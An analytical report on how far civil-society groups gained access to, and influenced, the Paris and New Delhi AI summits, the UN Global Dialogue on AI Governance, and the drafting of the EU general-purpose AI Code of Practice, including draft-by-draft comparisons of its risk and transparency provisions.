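The Paris summit statement is the best place to look for a clause that came from civil society, because many groups took part beforehand and the text changed so much from the Bletchley Declaration. Three passages are worth checking for civil-society origins.

The clearest match concerns work, where the signatories backed a "network of Observatories" to study how AI affects jobs. The French press kit, published before the summit, describes the working group on the future of work as building such a network with its partners, so the idea almost certainly came through that group. Unions had seats in it, but so did employers, academics and governments, and the press kit doesn't record who proposed the idea. The idea is also easy to accept, because a union can learn from an observatory how many of its members an algorithm has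 dismissed without those members gaining any right to appeal.

On energy, the citizens and experts in the consultation supported mandatory efficiency standards. The signatories instead welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique told Euronews that she looked forward to its results. Measurement could be a step towards standards, since a regulator can't easily limit energy use that nobody reports.

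The third passage is a promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed it in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* and pointed out that the Seoul text had no similar promise. The group did not claim to have caused the change. The Bletchley signatories had already mentioned disinformation, and France had planned its own projects on information manipulation, so the promise might well have appeared anyway.

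To show that civil society changed the outcome in any of these cases, someone would have to publish the requests, the drafts and the reasons for accepting or rejecting each request. Just before the Paris summit, Renaissance Numérique had asked for a "duty to respond to contributions", which would have produced some of that record. Without it, the fairest conclusion is that civil society probably helped broaden the subjects in the Paris statement, but there is no sign that it strengthened the commitments.

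Apart from its declaration, the summit launched Current AI, an initiative to fund "public interest AI", which Access Now welcomed. Funding for tools that don't depend on large companies could last longer than any declaration. But France, the host, had wanted such a platform from the start, so it and the groups seem to have shared this aim.

### New Delhi

The summit in India was much more open than earlier ones. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that recorded attendance was 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris, and that this was the first summit people could attend without an invitation. The government set up working groups and published what they produced. It also gave official status to events run by outside organisations and put some civil-society sessions on the main programme. One side event, run by the organisations of Hickok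 and colleagues, drew more than 400 people.

The organisers excluded civil society on the fourth day, when the Prime Minister, other heads of state and the chief executives of the large technology companies attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, criticised this on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. The closed day is better evidence of limited access than the panel's placement, because it was a deliberate choice, whereas some panel has to come last in such a large programme. Security for heads of state might explain a short guest list, but not why it included executives and left out their critics.

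Governments had also been working on the declaration well before the public arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), a restricted paper, gave EU governments a revised draft on 10 February. The draft opens with the same sentence as the final text, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026), published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*. The working groups could have influenced an earlier draft, but anyone who first made their case on a panel during the summit did so after governments had revised the text at least once.

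The United States and China both signed the declaration, and *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) counts 88 signatory countries. They adopted voluntary principles on matters such as wider access to AI resources. Hickok and colleagues report that this emphasis, which many groups in poorer countries had wanted, was broadly welcomed. They also find that the declaration falls short on human rights and has no mechanism for tracking whether commitments are kept. As in Paris, civil society's influence is difficult to separate from the host's interests, because the Indian government has strong reasons of its own to want cheaper access to chips and models.

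### The participation paradox

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" across these summits, in which organisers increasingly invite civil-society groups to speak at sessions and panels but mostly keep them out of setting the agenda and making decisions. Hickok and colleagues work for organisations that take part in the summits and want a larger role, so their claim is worth checking against the other evidence.

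Civil-society groups have gained more places at the summits, but it is less clear that their share has grown. Academia and civil society made up 46 of the 120 governments and institutions on the Bletchley list, or 38 percent, and most of the 600,000 people in New Delhi were presumably not campaigners. The biggest change was in who could take part. Unions got a working-group seat at the Paris summit, and the New Delhi summit included many organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America that would never have been included in a 100-person summit.

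The second half is right about the declarations but too strong about the agenda, at least in Paris. If the French account is accurate, civil-society members of the steering committee and working groups had some say in which projects the summit would launch. Hickok and colleagues allow for this by calling those groups' influence "variable". Being invited to help choose projects is worthwhile, but it is much less than having a say in what governments promise to do about companies.

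The summits gave companies access that they denied to civil-society groups. Companies were parties to the testing agreement at Bletchley, and their executives were present on the day that New Delhi closed to civil society. This weakens the argument that civil-society groups should be kept away from the text because they are unelected, while many of the governments answer to voters. Renaissance Numérique itself asks whether civil-society organisations are truly representative, but companies are unelected too. In Selznick's terms, companies were treated differently because they had something to bargain with, as the agricultural colleges did in the Tennessee Valley. A government can't test an unreleased model unless the company hands it over. Rights groups can offer their criticism and their good name, but the summits could go ahead without either.

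### Exclusion, tokenism or co-optation?

Exclusion is the best supported of the three. No unions were on the Bletchley list, civil-society groups could not enter on the most important day in New Delhi, and visas and travel costs kept some activists away from Paris. Throughout, outsiders were mostly kept out of drafting the declarations.

The term "tokenism" describes some of the panels, particularly in New Delhi, where many people could speak but the main decisions were made elsewhere. It describes the Paris working groups less well, because the observatory on jobs in the final statement appears to have come from one of them.

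To establish co-optation, one would first have to show that the groups' opposition weakened or that their presence lent the summits approval. The people who criticised the summits from inside don't seem to have gone quiet. The Bletchley dissenters published their statement during the summit, and Access Now criticised the Paris summit within days of attending. Nelson and Chinasa Okolo, who both signed the Bletchley statement, were publicly criticising the New Delhi summit more than two years later. Tegmark attacked the Paris declaration even though his institute had been a guest at Bletchley.

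These examples come from people who chose to speak up, and a group that softened its position to keep an invitation would leave little evidence of it. Most of the academic and civil-society guests at Bletchley did not sign the dissenting statement. Some liked the agenda, and others may never have seen the draft.

There is better evidence that hosts tried to use civil society's participation to suggest its approval. The French press kit says that open processes are needed to make decisions "informed and legitimate". The Paris statement begins by listing representatives of civil society among its participants and then says "we have identified priorities", although only governments and two intergovernmental bodies signed it. A casual reader could easily conclude that civil society had endorsed the text. The New Delhi declaration is more precise, since its "we" covers only participants from countries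 and international organisations. It is unclear whether the Paris wording persuaded anyone. The groups' objections were in the press within days, which probably limited its effect.

The summits are a weak example of co-optation. The organisers asked little of the civil-society groups that attended, which had signed nothing and had no permanent place in the process to lose by speaking out. The risk may rise if later summits offer groups more, because a group with a permanent place has a reason to protect it.

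### The UN Dialogue and the road to Geneva

The UN General Assembly has created a parallel process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, that gives outsiders somewhat more formal rights. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Civil-society groups and other outsiders could apply to co-chair its thematic discussions alongside states, according to the United Nations. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that civil society sent in more written submissions than any other kind of participant. The organisers also asked contributors how the Dialogue should work. Over 1,000 organisations from outside government took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

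Five civil-society coalitions reviewed the event in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the two ambassadors who chaired it, but found that groups had few chances to engage directly with governments and that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role. Among other things, they asked the UN to tell speakers when it puts them on the speaker list.

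The coalitions also said what they wanted the co-chairs' summary to include, so their gains are easier to check at the Dialogue than at the summits. They asked for a precautionary approach to developing AI, and for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. They also wanted poorer countries to be able to build and govern AI, not only use it. CADE's account of the summary gives prominence to this last request, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes the co-chairs' view that countries need "capacity, not access alone". Many governments of poorer countries would have asked for this without prompting. CADE's list of main themes doesn't include bans or a precautionary approach. As in Paris, the groups did best where their request suited governments and placed little burden on companies.

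The summary only records a discussion, and the UN has no power to enforce it. Aneja and Gupta point out that researchers and campaigners had documented most of the harms years earlier, and that the United States stayed away or played only a minor part. They argue that this makes another invitation to talk worth less than it seems.

The lasting gain from these meetings may be how groups have organised around them. Before the New Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as rights groups, started a project called MAP-AI with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. It has since made submissions to the UN Dialogue and held a planning workshop with the Swiss government. On 2 October 2026 it published an open letter endorsed by 80 organisations and individual experts.

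The Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* calls on governments to base AI rules on international human rights law and not to use urgency as an excuse to shut people out. The letter welcomes the recent warnings from AI company leaders and employees, but asks that they add to the concern about documented harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, rather than displace it. This repeats the argument of the 2023 letter in a friendlier tone. The endorsers also prefer several overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. Many people who worry about extreme risks would want such a treaty, so a summit host that adopted the letter in full would still leave part of civil society dissatisfied.

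Switzerland has at least asked for advice early. At the workshop in May 2026, its communications office told more than 65 participants that the format, date and scope of the Geneva summit were still open. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that participants asked for travel money, help with visas, a formal role in setting the agenda, and a public register of who is responsible for each commitment. They also wanted to know how their advice would be used in decisions. The Swiss said they wanted the summit to be as open to different groups as possible, but the workshop report records no promise on any of these requests.

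Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world, so the travel money matters a good deal. Switzerland is aiming to hold its summit in the second quarter of 2027, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the next Dialogue for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. A small organisation from Nairobi or Asunción that wants to influence both will need two sets of visas and flights within about three months, and someone to cover its ordinary work.

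## Who had access to the drafting of the EU code for general-purpose AI?

Hundreds of outside organisations could read and comment on each draft of the Code, an opportunity they never had at the summits. The companies the Code was meant for could do the same, and they also had separate meetings with the drafters, which the European Commission itself announced. Critics and defenders disagree about whether those meetings were reasonable and how much difference they made.

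### What the Code is for

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail open. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, protect them against cyberattacks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), though the provider can contest this.

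The Code turns these duties into specific measures, and a provider that prefers not to follow it must find another adequate way to show compliance. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, explained in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) that the Commission could give the finished Code "general validity" across the EU, or write common rules itself if the Code proved inadequate. The Code's wording may also outlast it, because it is expected to shape later technical standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

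Article 56 of the AI Act gives companies and civil society different roles in drafting a code. Under its third paragraph (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office "may invite" all companies that provide general-purpose AI models to help draw up the code, while civil society, other industry, academics and independent experts "may support the process". Under Recital 116, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the office similarly "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society.

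This wording gives neither side a right to a seat, since "may" applies to both. But lawmakers clearly expected providers to be more involved in the drafting, and the AI Office could probably have lawfully limited civil society to written comments. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the result "could be seen as a compromise", in which the office included civil society without having to and gave providers direct access.

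### How the drafting worked

The AI Office accepted applications from 30 July to 25 August 2024, so organisations had less than four weeks in the middle of summer to apply. They also had to be on the EU's Transparency Register, its public list of groups that lobby it. Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 approved organisations. A public consultation ran alongside and drew more than 430 responses. The kick-off meeting on 30 September had nearly 1,000 online attendees, including individual academics and experts.

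Participants could join any of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others covered how companies should identify systemic risks, reduce them, and manage them internally. To read everyone's comments and write the text, the AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who were academics and other independent experts who had volunteered.

Participants did not vote on the Code. The AI Office said only that the final text should "reflect the different submissions as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. A participant's influence therefore depended on persuading the thirteen people who wrote it, which made time with them valuable.

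The chairs produced three drafts, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The working groups began meeting four days after the first draft came out and six days after the third. Participants had until 28 November to comment in writing on the first draft, according to the notice *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. They sent their last comments at the end of March, and the chairs then worked in private. The AI Office had planned to publish the code in April but published it on 10 July, so the closed stage lasted more than three months.

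### Two ways to reach the chairs

Providers attended the same working groups and plenaries as everyone else, but they also had additional access. The shared meetings worked differently for participants who had no other access.

| | Model providers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Separate meetings with the chairs | Workshops throughout the drafting, starting in October 2024 | One workshop, after the third draft |
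| Form of discussion | The chairs put guiding questions to the companies and discussed the answers | In the shared meetings, people sent questions in advance and others voted on them |
| Knowledge of who else took part | A group of about 30 companies | No full list of individual participants |
| Staff | Often large policy teams | Often one or two people for the whole process |

The first provider workshop took place on 23 October, before the first draft existed and almost four weeks before the working groups met to discuss it. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) names two sources for that draft, the public consultation and the workshop. Anyone could answer the consultation, but only providers could also discuss their answers with the drafters before writing began.

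The order of the later meetings also favoured providers. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* put the working groups in the week of 13 January 2025 and the provider workshops a week later, and repeated that order in March. Companies could therefore hear everyone's objections in the shared meetings and respond to them privately the following week. A plenary closed each round, but it had too many participants to give others the access that providers had in the workshops.

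The AI Office recognised that private meetings might look unfair and promised to send all participants a record of them. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the discussions would follow Chatham House rules, meaning that people could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the office would circulate "high-level meeting minutes". Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that these minutes never reached participants. If that is right, it was a serious failure, because a rights group can't rebut an argument it has never heard. The claim rests on unnamed sources, though, so it is less certain than the existence of the workshops.

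In the shared meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where the audience could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes sidestepped the controversial ones. According to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, there was no chat, and people could respond to a speaker only with emojis. Participants could not unmute themselves. They could apply for a speaking slot, but sometimes had to do so before seeing the document they wanted to speak about.

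Voting on questions works best for people who can organise votes. A small group with a specialised concern needs to find others who share it, and here it had no full list of participants to search. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for one, didn't get it, and ended up writing down every name visible on the screen and looking people up afterwards "to see if they were like-minded or not."

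Short deadlines applied to companies too, but they hurt small organisations more. One person covering all four working groups may have to read a technical draft, consult members and prepare questions within days, while a company can divide that work among its staff. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning, which made planning even harder. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, about a "rushed procedure".

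Civil-society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft, when, van der Geest said, "they told us there would only be minor changes possible." The chairs may have been honest about how little time remained, and they may have told providers the same thing in March. But providers had already had several chances to ask for major changes in private. A first civil-society workshop in October or November would have taken the AI Office perhaps a day and been far more useful to the groups.

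### How strong is the evidence?

Most of what is publicly known about these meetings from the participants' side comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published on 30 April 2025 with LobbyControl, a German group that also campaigns against corporate lobbying. The report draws on interviews with insiders, confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states, a paper from the employers' federation BusinessEurope, the writers' complaint to Virkkunen, and an account of a private meeting between Google and the Commission.

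The evidence for the two groups' claims varies a good deal. Providers certainly had separate access, since official documents describe the workshops in advance. The evidence about how the shared meetings worked is fairly strong, because named participants from different organisations described consistent problems. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some in civil society accused the AI Office of privileging US companies, while others applauded the inclusiveness of the process but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier.

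It is harder to show that this access weakened the Code. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers to argue against one of the mandatory risks, which is good evidence that they coordinated, and the next draft moved closer to their position. But they sent those papers to national governments. Member states had their own meetings with the chairs through the AI Board, so the chairs could have heard the companies' arguments there even without the provider workshops. The US government also pressed the Commission directly, in a letter criticising the Code. Equal treatment in the official meetings would have left both routes open.

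The sources were not a random sample of participants either. The European Writers' Council confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that two of its representatives had spoken to the investigators about how the process pushed creative workers and civil society aside. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a campaign group than people who found the meetings adequate, and the published account includes no interview with anyone who represented a provider. The Commission and the AI Office didn't reply to the investigators before publication. None of this makes the named participants' descriptions false.

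### The consultants' ties to AI companies

The investigators also looked at the consortium that the Commission had hired to help the AI Office run the process. Its members were two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). All three had links to companies that the Code would cover.

- Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the Code.
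- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can comment on its research priorities.

On 4 June 2025, the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the conduct of EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, so the Commission should have rejected them, as Kroet reported for Euronews in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Under EU financial rules, the Commission must reject contractors whose conflicting interests could affect their impartiality. The groups had already asked the Commission follow-up questions and received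 no answer, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

The Ombudsman had already warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. This was most likely the case Keating describes in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*, in which the Commission had hired part of the investment company BlackRock to study how banking rules should deal with environmental and social risks. The Ombudsman ruled that the Commission had not properly considered the conflict of interest.

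How much the consultants' ties mattered depends on which tasks they performed. Sending out invitations and collecting questions would have given them little influence over the text. Insiders told the investigators that the consortium also reviewed or summarised written comments before they were used in the drafting. That would be a much more sensitive task, since the chairs had hundreds of submissions and a few weeks between drafts, and might have relied heavily on summaries. Wavestone would not say which tasks the consortium performed, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

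It is also unclear whether the consultants stood to gain more from a weak code or a strict one. A firm that sells Microsoft's products benefits when customers buy more AI, and may not want to annoy Microsoft. But Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and demanding rules tend to create more of that work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion, but still thought the ties could be a problem from a democratic point of view.

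The Ombudsman doesn't appear to have published a decision on this complaint. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, named three ongoing inquiries involving AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None concerned the consultants, though one concerned possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code, including on reporting energy use.

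### The case for meeting providers separately

Google thought the process was unfair to companies. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. It was right about the numbers. Fifteen US companies accounted for nearly half of the reported invitations to the provider workshops, which implies just over 30 providers, compared with about 350 other organisations. But the chairs' task was to synthesise the comments, so being outnumbered was less of a disadvantage than it would have been in a vote. Many of the 350 were also businesses or academics with no particular reason to oppose Google. The large number of participants mostly meant that each one got less time in meetings.

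The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about the same channels is very hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of provider-only workshops.

A better defence in that announcement is that providers are the Code's "main addressees" and should be able to discuss it directly with its drafters. Providers know which tests they already run and which proposed measures would be unworkable. They also have to be willing to sign. An anonymous civil-society participant accepted at least part of this, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that if the companies stayed out, the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The participant thought the drafters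 were therefore trying to give companies just enough to get them to sign.

As at the summits, companies had bargaining power. They didn't need a majority in the working groups as long as they could credibly refuse to sign the code.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argues that the Commission needed companies' signatures much less than it seemed to think. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and those that don't must prove that their own methods are as effective. The Commission could also adopt the Code, perhaps in a stricter form, without any company's agreement. On this view, officials gave companies bargaining power by treating signatures as the measure of success. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final.

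The argument is persuasive on the law but perhaps too optimistic about the politics. The Commission had just promised to reduce burdens on business and was facing pressure from Washington, so it would have found it hard to impose a code that every major developer had rejected. Doing so might also have led to long disputes over whether each company's alternative was good enough. These were sound reasons to find out early what providers could accept.

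Those reasons justify the private workshops with providers, but the AI Office could still have circulated the minutes, shared a participant list and offered civil society a workshop before the first draft. It also could not easily defend the workshops by citing commercial secrecy, because each company would have been speaking in front of its competitors.

Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati also make a more serious allegation about the closed final stage. On 30 June 2025, ten days before the code was published, they wrote that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. In the earlier rounds, everyone could at least read the same draft. If this account is correct, companies were now commenting on wording that their critics had not seen. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati works on EU rules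 at The Future Society, so both were well placed to hear about such meetings. But they were writing an opinion article and did not explain how they knew. Regnier made his denial two months earlier, so he was not responding to their allegation.

### Has access improved since?

The AI Office used a similar model for its next code, on labelling AI-generated content. The code helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules on marking synthetic images, audio, video and text, and on disclosing deep fakes. The European Commission invited civil-society organisations and academics to take part alongside AI companies. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, independent experts again prepared the text through a "multi-stakeholder process", and the code is also voluntary.

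Civil society was also invited the first time, so its invitation this time is not a sign of progress. The inequality arose later, in who met the chairs, when they met, and which papers they saw. It is unclear whether providers again had their own workshops. The argument for giving them special access would be weaker in this case, because the labelling rules also bind deployers, the organisations that use generative AI in their own work. The rules could apply to a newspaper that publishes AI-written articles as much as to the company that built the model.

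Technical standards are the one area where an outside body has asked the Commission to change its practice. Corporate Europe Observatory made a separate complaint about them, and the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, addressed to the Commission's president. The complaint resembles the one about the Code. According to the Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, CEN and CENELEC, which write the standards, don't have to disclose who works on them and don't publish minutes of their meetings. The campaigners also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a fair balance of interests.

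On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply. In a case about dangerous chemicals closed in 2025, the Commission did not accept the office's recommendations, and Anjinho could only repeat that it needed to do more. The request on AI standards also came late for anyone hoping to influence the first texts, because CEN and CENELEC had given them to a smaller drafting group more than a year earlier.

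## Did civil society change what the EU code says?

Civil-society groups probably changed the Code, but mostly by getting back some of what earlier drafts had contained, and they lost a good deal on public transparency. Their influence is easier to check here than at the summits because anyone can compare the three drafts with the final text.

This section follows five demands through all four versions of the code. Civil society groups wanted providers to treat discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks. They wanted the same for AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII), such as fake nude pictures of a real person. They also asked for outside testing of the most capable models, public access to companies' safety documents, and checks on whether training data infringes copyright.

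The safety documents are the Framework, which is a provider's general plan for managing systemic risks, and the Model Report, which sets out the risks of a particular model and the reasons for releasing it.

The first draft's risks and copyright measures appear in DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* and in the feedback survey the European Commission sent to participants. The table compares them with the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final text, whose systemic risk rules are in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

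| Demand | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and other rights risks | Large-scale discrimination on the main list | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the main list; privacy on a secondary list | For "potential consideration" | Examples that providers "will draw upon" |
| CSAM and NCII | Not among the six listed risks | "Additional risks for consideration" | For "potential consideration" | Examples that providers "will draw upon" |
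| Outside evaluation | Proposed, but too weak for some respondents | Only if the provider lacks evidence of safety or expertise | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required, with exceptions for similar models and failed searches |
| Public transparency | Stricter than the second draft | Publish "their Framework and their Model Reports or similar documents" | Publish "where necessary" | Publish a "summarised version", "if and insofar as necessary" |
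| Copyright checks | "Documentation of data sources and authorisations" | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to check outside datasets | Six measures, down from eleven | Five measures; the main ones cover only web crawling |

Compared with the second draft, the final code's provisions on outside evaluation are stronger, those on abuse images are about the same, and those on discrimination and publication are clearly weaker. The copyright provisions are harder to judge because the drafters both shortened the list of measures and changed their scope.

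### The discrimination clause

In the first draft, large-scale discrimination was one of six systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and large-scale manipulation. Signatories had to base their risk assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

The second draft kept discrimination on the mandatory list but narrowed it to illegal discrimination and excluded deliberate misuse of models. The rights risks on its secondary list were privacy, surveillance and harmful content. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre policy brief (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), suggests that this draft had already made discrimination optional, but the draft's wording shows otherwise.

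In their papers to national governments, Google and Microsoft used identical words to oppose treating discrimination as a mandatory risk. The code's third draft then moved discrimination to an appendix headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

A week later, the digital-rights group CDT (the Center for Democracy and Technology) explained why this mattered in practice in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Providers had to define levels of severity for every mandatory risk, including a level they would find unacceptable, and have a procedure for withholding a model if their safeguards weren't good enough. Neither requirement applied to risks in the appendix unless the provider selected them.

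The drafters' legal argument rested on the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose a new model ranks job applicants and marks down people with foreign-sounding names, just as much weaker models did before it. On the drafters' reading, this bias is not a systemic risk, even if thousands of employers use the model, because it isn't specific to the model's advanced capabilities. They added that other laws, such as the EU's data protection and platform rules, dealt better with such risks.

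CDT answered both points. The Act's preamble names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models, and it treats risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it, so greater capability can worsen discrimination. As for the other laws, the platform rules require risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may also be unable to fix a bias that comes from the model.

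The Act supports both readings. The drafters' version fits the opening words of the definition, while CDT's fits the preamble and the rest of the definition, which mentions fundamental rights by name.

The Act's negotiators soon took CDT's side. On 25 March, the news service MLex reported on a letter to the Commission from the members of the European Parliament who had led work on the law and representatives of the Spanish presidency of the Council. They argued that the definition of systemic risk did not need to be narrowed further.

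Sixteen organisations and individuals involved in the drafting then sent Commissioner Virkkunen their own letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, which cited the lawmakers in support. The signatories included rights groups such as ARTICLE 19, the children's organisation 5Rights, the European Writers' Council, and The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work largely on advanced AI. They asked the Commission to include CSAM, NCII and risks to fundamental rights "in the list of types of systemic risk". Among other problems, they warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks the company itself had selected.

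The final text gave civil society groups part of what they wanted. An appendix names fundamental rights as one of five types of risk. It also includes non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the examples that providers "will draw upon" when they list possible systemic risks. Signatories can therefore no longer ignore discrimination entirely. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch non-profit, likewise describes this list as part of the risk identification that signatories must carry out.

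But discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, which now has four entries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must treat those four as systemic. They first have to decide whether discrimination is systemic, and a systemic risk must still be "specific to high-impact capabilities". The company with the biased recruitment model could therefore consider the bias, conclude that it fails this test, and do nothing more about it under the Code. Torchio and Goodger overlook this difference when they write that the final version doesn't distinguish between systemic risks. For rights groups, the final version is better than the third draft but worse than the first.

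### What caused the late changes?

Company pressure probably contributed to the demotion of discrimination, but there are other possible causes. According to the joint letter, the drafters had explained that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Only one of those frameworks set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse images. If the drafters copied the frameworks' scope, discrimination could have dropped out even without the papers from Google and Microsoft. The second draft also already contained part of the legal argument, because it made a link to high-impact capabilities the first consideration for identifying systemic risks.

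The lawmakers' letter was probably the most important cause of the partial reversal. Its senders had negotiated the definition that the drafters were interpreting, so they could speak about its purpose with more authority than any campaign group. The drafters don't seem to have changed their minds, which suggests they gave way to pressure more than to argument. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter asked the Commission to make clear that these duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

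Civil-society groups added to that pressure and may have helped create it. CDT published its legal case a week before the lawmakers' letter became public, though there is no evidence that the lawmakers relied on it. The criticism, both letters and the deadline for written comments all fell within three weeks of the third draft. Most of this feedback pushed in the same direction, so the timing can't show which of it had an effect.

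The groups' work inside the process is equally hard to separate from their public campaigning, because the same organisations did both. They could have written the joint letter without seats, since the third draft was public. Seats let them submit comments, but the AI Office promised to keep survey responses confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the submissions with the final wording unless participants publish them.

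#### Publication

The record is clearest on public transparency, where companies won. In a box explaining changes in the second draft, the drafters say they revised the publication rule after "provider feedback that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome". They let companies remove sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do society little good. Providers also feared that sending a Model Report to the AI Office might become a request for approval. In another box, the drafters reassured them that the report was due only when the model went on the market.

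Providers kept that concession in the final Code, which still requires full reports only at release. Torchio and Goodger call this dangerous because regulators may discover a new risk too late.

The third draft weakened publication further by requiring it only "where necessary" to assess and reduce systemic risks. CDT objected that this made secrecy the default. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four working groups, complained that the separate transparency rules for all general-purpose models required providers to disclose only their contact details.

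The final text kept the "necessary" condition and reduced the published documents to summaries. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that several members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute. They also complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes. Their complaint supports the allegation by Nemitz and Oueslati that some companies saw the late text before their critics did. But "reportedly" suggests that the lawmakers were relying on other people's accounts, so their complaint may not be independent confirmation.

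#### Outside evaluation

Companies did not win every argument. After the first draft, some respondents wanted any outside assessment to be voluntary, and providers worried that strict rules would turn it into a form of prior approval. Other respondents insisted on mandatory testing before release. The drafters compromised in the second draft by requiring outside assessors only if a provider couldn't show that its model added no new risk, or if the provider lacked the expertise to judge.

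CDT thought the third draft strengthened this requirement. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video evidence, complained at the time that the draft moved away from making outside evaluation the default, according to its *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The wording supports CDT's reading, because providers now had to obtain outside assessments unless they could show that a model was sufficiently safe.

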